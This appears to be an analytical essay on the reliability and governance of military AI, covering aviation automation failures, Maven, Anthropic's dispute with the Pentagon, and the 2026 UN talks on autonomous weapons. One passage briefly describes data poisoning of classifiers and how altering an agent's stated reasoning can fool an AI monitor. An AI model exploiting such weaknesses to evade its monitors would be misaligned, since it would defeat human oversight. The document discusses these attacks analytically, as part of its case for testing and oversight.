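Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to help prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, in keeping with Boeing's approach, but Boeing did not explain the change to them well, and an override is little use to pilots who don't know what they are overriding. A Lion Air jet crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines jet in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots had not responded in the way Boeing assumed when it rated the hazard. MCAS may have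 broken one of Boeing's design principles, which was to build on pilots' past training and experience.

In June 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus flying over the Atlantic, and the autopilot shut off. The crew's actions then stalled the aircraft. It warned them of the stall, but it also gave so many other alerts that they struggled to understand what was happening. Airbus's automation normally makes stalls rare, and the crash raised concern that pilots were losing the skills they would need without it. Hawley described the same problem in Patriot crews.

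The alerts about old Iranian records were soft limits, and CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed them. A hard limit would have kept any target with an expired record away from the approving officer until an analyst had checked it. It could also do harm, for instance by blocking an attack on a launcher about to fire from a site whose record expired last week. One compromise is an override that requires a named officer to enter a reason. This adds a few minutes to a planned strike and leaves evidence of who made the choice.

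Armed forces will find it harder than airlines to keep training and design matched. Pilots typically fly one type of aircraft, and retraining them for another is expensive enough that some airlines operate only one type. Soldiers change posts every few years, and a supplier may update targeting software within days.

### Errors that procedures cannot remove

Some errors come from the trained model itself, and better instructions to users will not correct them. In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, for example, well-trained staff might have rejected the invalid plans that one faulty algorithm produced, but only changing the algorithm could have improved its plans.

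Maven's image recognition had a similar limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that its developers first trained it on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the US military wanted to track refugee movements, the software was of little use until satellites had collected Ukrainian images to retrain it. A procedure against relying on Maven in Ukraine would have prevented mistakes, but it would not have given analysts a tool that worked.

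Procedures are least effective when a model misses something. To find missed launchers, reviewers would have to search all the video themselves, which is the work Maven was meant to save them.

Training a vehicle's crew cannot restore what a language model loses when engineers compress it to fit the vehicle's hardware. The WARBENCH tests measured this loss.

Enemies can cause errors deliberately. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign and made an image classifier mistake it for a speed-limit sign. A driver would not be fooled, and Americans for Responsible Innovation treats such attacks as a reason to keep people involved. That argument is good where an operator sees the object itself and has time to look, but weaker where the operator sees only a label or the enemy has built a decoy that also fools people.

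Poisoned training data are even harder for the operator to notice, because the model may consistently identify a type of civilian vehicle as military while otherwise working normally. The developer therefore has to check where the data came from. Software that monitors other software is also vulnerable. For example, an enemy who can alter an agent's stated reasoning can mislead an AI judge that monitors it. Armed forces publish very little about how well their classifiers withstand such attacks, so outsiders can't say how serious the problem is in deployed systems.

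Modern models are also harder to repair than Patriot was. Patriot and Aegis follow explicit rules, and engineers can rewrite a rule that proves too broad, such as Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. A neural network has no such rule to rewrite, so its developers retrain and retest it without being sure that they have removed the cause of the problem. It may still behave unexpectedly, as one language model did when it cooperated in one strategic game but always went to war in a slightly different one.

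An organisation can contain all these faults by restricting where it uses a model or by requiring a second source for each target, but only developers can build a model without them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers know some of these weaknesses better than their customers do, and one supplier, Anthropic, tried to set limits on use based on that knowledge. It had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 and won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon asked it to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

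One of Anthropic's two reasons concerned the model's operating envelope, and the other concerned policy. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, the company mainly argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

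The department held that elected leaders and commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that a vendor must not have a veto. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, said that Anthropic's executives had proposed in a meeting that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. If a commander had to make such a call during an attack, the department's objection would be serious. Michael also warned that the military could not see inside the model, which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

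Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. The company refused, and on that day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The judge noted that the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

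Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September. Two of three judges upheld Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. They found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

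On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

Neither ruling settles who should set limits on military AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the government and argues that a vendor creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic says the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors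 unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic's restrictions were a weaker safeguard than either side's language suggested. They existed only in the contract, so they depended on the department keeping its word. The California court found it undisputed that the company could not enforce them technically, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. One supplier's limit also changes little unless its competitors adopt it, because the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

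Suppliers have a strong claim to be heard on what their models can do reliably, because they have seen the models fail in ways a buyer may not discover for months. They have a weaker claim to decide what a democracy's armed forces may lawfully do, since voters can't remove a company's executives. But the department, which has halved the staff of its independent test office, is also an imperfect judge of its own limits. Congress could write rules that bind both the department and every supplier, so that nobody would have to consult a company during an attack.

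### Certifying designs before purchase

A supplier can share what it knows with the military without having a veto. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require AI systems to meet standards of privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card", a document stating what data the developers used, where that data has gaps, in which conditions the system works or degrades, how it has failed, and for which missions it should not be used. Anthropic could have recorded its doubts about autonomous warfare on such a card.

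The timing is the best part of the proposal, because a company has a strong reason to disclose its training data when it wants a contract and much less reason once the customer depends on its product. The proposal could therefore help the Air Force get this information from its secretive vendors.

But much of the evidence doesn't exist before the purchase. Soldiers in Ukraine reportedly had trouble with the HX-2's catapult and touch controls, problems that its maker could have missed in its own trials. Proving reliability is also expensive. To show a failure rate below one in 100, the maker of a drone that destroys itself on impact would have to use up 299 drones without a failure before it had a customer. Large companies could afford that more easily than new ones.

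A certificate also goes out of date when the model changes. The Pentagon already partly addresses this for Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and outside cloud providers test each new version before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. Certificates for agents that change through memory would also need expiry conditions.

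The standards are unfinished. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that current certification procedures were developed for conventional weapons and offer little clarity on how to measure AI. They suggest stricter oversight for any system that needs machine learning to work and helps select targets or apply force, even if it only gives advice. That criterion would cover Maven, which Directive 3000.09 apparently does not cover. Explainability is the hardest of the five proposed standards to certify, because nobody can yet fully explain why a large neural network produced a particular answer.

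Certification could even make users less careful, since the West Point cadets followed advice more readily when they had read that the adviser was extensively tested. Operators therefore need to see the card's list of failures and unsuitable missions, not just that the system passed.

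## Can states hold one another to safe practice?

If a country's leaders expect an opponent that doesn't certify its weapons to field AI weapons first, they may cut their own tests short. Governments have sought rules to remove this temptation for more than a decade. They have made several sets of promises, but none is legally binding or lets one state check whether another is complying.

### Why a rival can weaken testing

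Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety. Each state would prefer to test its weapons fully but fears fielding them late, so states may field weapons they have not properly tested. Scharre treats this as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure.

A simple game shows when this happens. Suppose fielding a weapon before its rival is worth three points to a state, and fielding it after the rival costs three. Skipping the full tests costs two points in expected accidents. The state's results are then:

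| | The rival tests fully | The rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| The state tests fully | 0 | −3 |
| The state fields early | +1 | −2 |

Fielding early is better by one point whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip the tests and get −2, when both could have had 0. But if accidents lose a state four points, the bottom row becomes −1 and −4, and full testing is better whatever the rival does. The outcome depends on whether leaders think the benefit of a lead outweighs the harm from accidents, and they can misjudge both.

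Scharre objects to the phrase "arms race" partly because leaders who believe they are in one may take more shortcuts. He also thinks it is inaccurate, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He uses Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivals' military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal 4 or 5 per cent. One estimate put US military spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

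That figure is badly out of date, since the Pentagon has requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone. But Wallace's test concerns the total defence budgets of two rivals, so one country's request for one group isn't enough to show whether this is an arms race.

People who want restraint also talk of a race. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was well under way, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. If Scharre is right about the effect of such language, their warning could add to the pressure they want to reduce.

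Scharre describes a second danger, in which each side automates more of its decisions to keep up with the other until neither can control the pace of fighting. Something similar happens in financial markets, where trading programs have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, but no authority can halt two armies in the same way.

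### Do commanders avoid unreliable weapons anyway?

Scharre accepts that armed forces have their own strong reasons to want equipment that works. They often make it sturdier than civilian equivalents, even if it becomes heavier or harder to use. Even Ukraine, which has more reason to hurry than almost any other country, paused further orders of the HX-2 drone after poor results at the front.

However, this self-interest works best against faults that appear quickly. A crew will notice within days if its drones won't take off, but it could fly working drones for months without meeting the one situation in which they mistake a civilian lorry for a military one. Commanders may therefore reject a weapon that often fails but accept one that makes rare, terrible errors, which are also the hardest to find in tests.

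Armed forces also accept accidents that few civilian employers would. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, according to Scharre.

His clearest example of a shortcut is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Although the case is good evidence that hurry leads to missed tests, it only weakly supports the claim that international competition causes the hurry.

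Submarine accident records provide some evidence that competition alone does not determine safety. The American and Soviet fleets were each other's main rivals, but Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate. He attributes the US submarine force's very low rate to rigorous procedures. If he is right, an organisation can keep high standards under the same competitive pressure as its rival.

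For AI, the closest thing to direct evidence is the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy. It treats moving too slowly as more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI, which is close to the reasoning Scharre feared. But when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the operational test office, he cited waste as well as speed, so rivalry explains at most part of that decision.

### What an inspector could see

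In the game above, both states gain if both test, so they have reason to agree to test. Each also gains by secretly breaking the agreement, so each will want to check on the other.

Inspectors can count missiles. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could check how many warheads a chosen missile carried, and satellites could watch the silos between inspections.

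A rule that a person must approve every attack is much harder to check. Suppose an inspector sees that a drone will not attack until somebody presses a button. The owner could later remove that requirement with a software update, and the drone would look the same. To detect the change, the inspector would have to examine the code in each drone after every update.

States are unlikely to share the source code or training data of their military AI with one another. During UN talks in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the group's report should require states to do so, according to a United Nations transcript. Armed forces have a security reason to refuse as well as a commercial one, because an enemy who knows how a classifier works can fool it more easily.

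Outsiders would also struggle to check testing. Satellite images can show drones at a test range, but not which software version they were running or whether anybody acted on the failures. A record of who approved each strike would help investigators after an incident, if the state that kept it had not altered it. Even an accurate record might show only that an officer pressed a button, not whether the officer had enough time or independent information to judge the target.

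The institutions that test military AI are easier to observe than the weapons themselves. A foreign government can read the Pentagon's test manuals and the budget of its test office. These documents do not prove that any particular weapon is safe, but a state that pays for independent testers has given better evidence of its intentions than one that only issues principles.

Bans are easier to enforce when the forbidden weapon has a distinct physical form. Members of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines must destroy their stocks, and a newly laid mine is strong evidence of a violation. An autonomous drone, by contrast, may be physically identical to one that waits for human approval before attacking.

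One way to reduce this problem is to define a weapon by what it can do. The chair of the UN expert group recorded that the group's description of autonomous weapons depends on whether a system "is capable of" working autonomously, not on what its designers intended. Under a ban worded this way, an inspector who found an autonomous mode would not have to prove that anyone had used it. But the owner could still delete the mode before the inspection and reinstall it afterwards.

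### The promises so far

The broadest American-led text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States launched it in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 states support it, but China and Russia do not. It covers all military AI, including decision-support systems such as Maven. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version does not.

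The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at The Hague in 2023. About as many supported a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

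The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. In 2023, 164 states supported an Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC (2024). The United States voted for that resolution but against a successor in 2025.

The most detailed work takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the treaty's expert group, deals only with autonomous weapons. A treaty based on it would therefore not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve, such as the systems used in Gaza and Iran.

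| Text | Testing | Training | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Rigorous tests for each defined use, throughout the system's life | Users and approving officials should understand the system's limits and the risk of automation bias | Senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and users can switch off a system that misbehaves |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Further talks on test procedures | Further talks on training programmes | Appropriate human involvement, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
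| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | No standard | No standard | Concern about the issue and calls for more talks |
| CCW expert group's draft, December 2025 | Tests that include realistic simulations of use | Training for operators and their chain of command | Limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon |

The CCW draft also told states to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, to reduce automation bias, and to investigate incidents that might violate the law of war. These are sensible responses to known problems, but the draft left the investigations to each state's own internal procedures and used "should" rather than "must" for the measures on testing and training. It encouraged states to exchange practices on legal reviews, but left this voluntary.

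### What negotiators removed in September

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive deletions, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia Reported to Have Weakened Safety Provisions in UN Talks on AI Weapons", Tan, 2026). They removed requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", that users consider ethics, and that people review targets selected by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports the removal of the review requirement.

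Both countries sent about ten lawyers to the closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Some states had wanted changes in the opposite direction. Mexico, for example, had welcomed adding predictability, explainability and traceability to the text, according to another United Nations transcript.

Delegations gave their views of the result at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States praised the group for agreeing on a description of these weapons and explaining how human judgement and control support compliance with the law. Austria said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the outcome was well below its expectations.

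France supported the report but listed what it still lacked, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on how far a system may change its own mission, and technical detail on testing. These matter particularly for AI, which can change after it is tested. The United States also wanted more work on when states should review modifications.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report, and Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, describe most of the competing proposals:

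| Who | What they sought |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding treaty, negotiated within a year |
| The conference's Swiss chair | Two years to negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations that left the legal status of the result open |
| The United States | Five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement |
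| Russia | No commitment to "negotiate" |

Israel also opposed binding rules. Supporters of a treaty had a clear majority, although the counts differ slightly. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, lists 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), that figure includes states that were merely open to negotiating a treaty. Bot Mutiny counts more than 100.

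A majority wasn't enough, because the CCW works by consensus and any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, this had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, a new version still had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

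The final decision gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide later whether to make it legally binding, and Russia or the United States could then block a binding version.

Reports divide the blame differently between Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* emphasise Russia's opposition, while Jurist and Løvold hold both countries responsible. Løvold's account suggests that Russia was the last obstacle that night, but the United States had also wanted a non-binding result and helped weaken the text earlier in the week.

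Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules at once. Both views are reasonable. The group's previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument. The group now has a deadline and the task of producing one, though a state that wants no treaty has given up very little.

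### A treaty or national rules?

Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Those laws require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to take precautions, but do not specify how well an operator must be able to predict what an autonomous weapon will attack. Austria fears that each country will answer such questions differently.

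According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN and the ICRC want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their operators cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people. The second ban would be clearer in practice, because the first would require states to agree how much risk makes a weapon "unpredictable".

Russia replies that the law of war already applies to these weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. That is possible, since a machine does not tire or panic, but a state can show that its weapons reduce harm only by testing them well, so the argument supports strict testing as much as it opposes a ban.

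The United States prefers guidelines and more expert discussion of how existing law applies. India wants rules that don't hold back legitimate research or stigmatise the technology, and says countries face different security conditions.

Treaty supporters answer that existing law has not produced a shared standard after ten years of discussion, and that another round of talks with no clear aim will not either. Panama suggested limiting the group's meetings to at most five days a year if it was only going to repeat itself.

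Some campaigners now want to move treaty talks out of the CCW. Løvold writes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere, where no single country has a veto, as supporters of the landmine and cluster-munition bans successfully did. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks could deepen divisions. Japan stressed that it is valuable to have a forum that includes the major military powers.

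The landmine treaty gives both sides some support. More than 160 countries joined it, and it led many of them to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw because they wanted mines to defend their borders. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure, as the countries with the most reason to join may be those least likely to use such weapons.

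### Confidence-building measures

States that cannot agree on limits can still reduce the risk of misunderstanding each other through confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information or agreeing how ships should behave when they meet. Scharre and Michael Horowitz collected several such measures for military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021).

Rivals could share how they test their weapons without sharing the results. A state loses little by explaining how it keeps test data from developers, and it benefits if a rival's drones become less likely to attack by mistake. In September the United States proposed voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, and India also wanted to exchange good practice. States would still hide the conditions in which their weapons fail, since an enemy could create those conditions.

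An incident channel lets one government tell another that an attack was a mistake. Suppose an American drone boat rams a Chinese patrol vessel after misreading a radar return. A quick call could keep China from treating the collision as the start of a battle. The usual model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together and provided for regular meetings to discuss incidents.

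A communication channel between governments helps in a crisis only if both sides answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. AI adds another difficulty, because a government could blame software for an attack it had ordered. If the software really was at fault, records from the AI-controlled craft could support that explanation, provided the government was willing to release them.

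Distinctive lights, flags or radio signals could mark autonomous craft. A captain who knew that an approaching boat had no crew would not expect it to answer a radio call, and might keep a greater distance. Such markings are mostly useful in peacetime, since few forces would mark their craft for an enemy in war. A state could also misuse them by marking a crewed boat as autonomous to excuse reckless manoeuvres.

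States can more easily promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, because leaders already want to control that decision themselves. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment publicly in 2022. No outsider can verify it fully, but a state would gain less by breaking it than by secretly automating its air defences. The promise also covers only part of the danger, because a president who decides personally may still rely on a false warning from software.

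### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their accounts of the meeting, but they did not sign a treaty or describe how they would carry out the agreement.

The United States and China discussed broader measures in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In its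 account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted.

The 2024 nuclear understanding is narrower than the one Bessent described, but better documented. The one he described has no text, so nobody can say what "involved" requires. If it means approving each shot, the United States could no longer let Patriot or Aegis fire automatically at incoming missiles. If switching on the automatic mode is enough, both countries could keep such weapons as they are.
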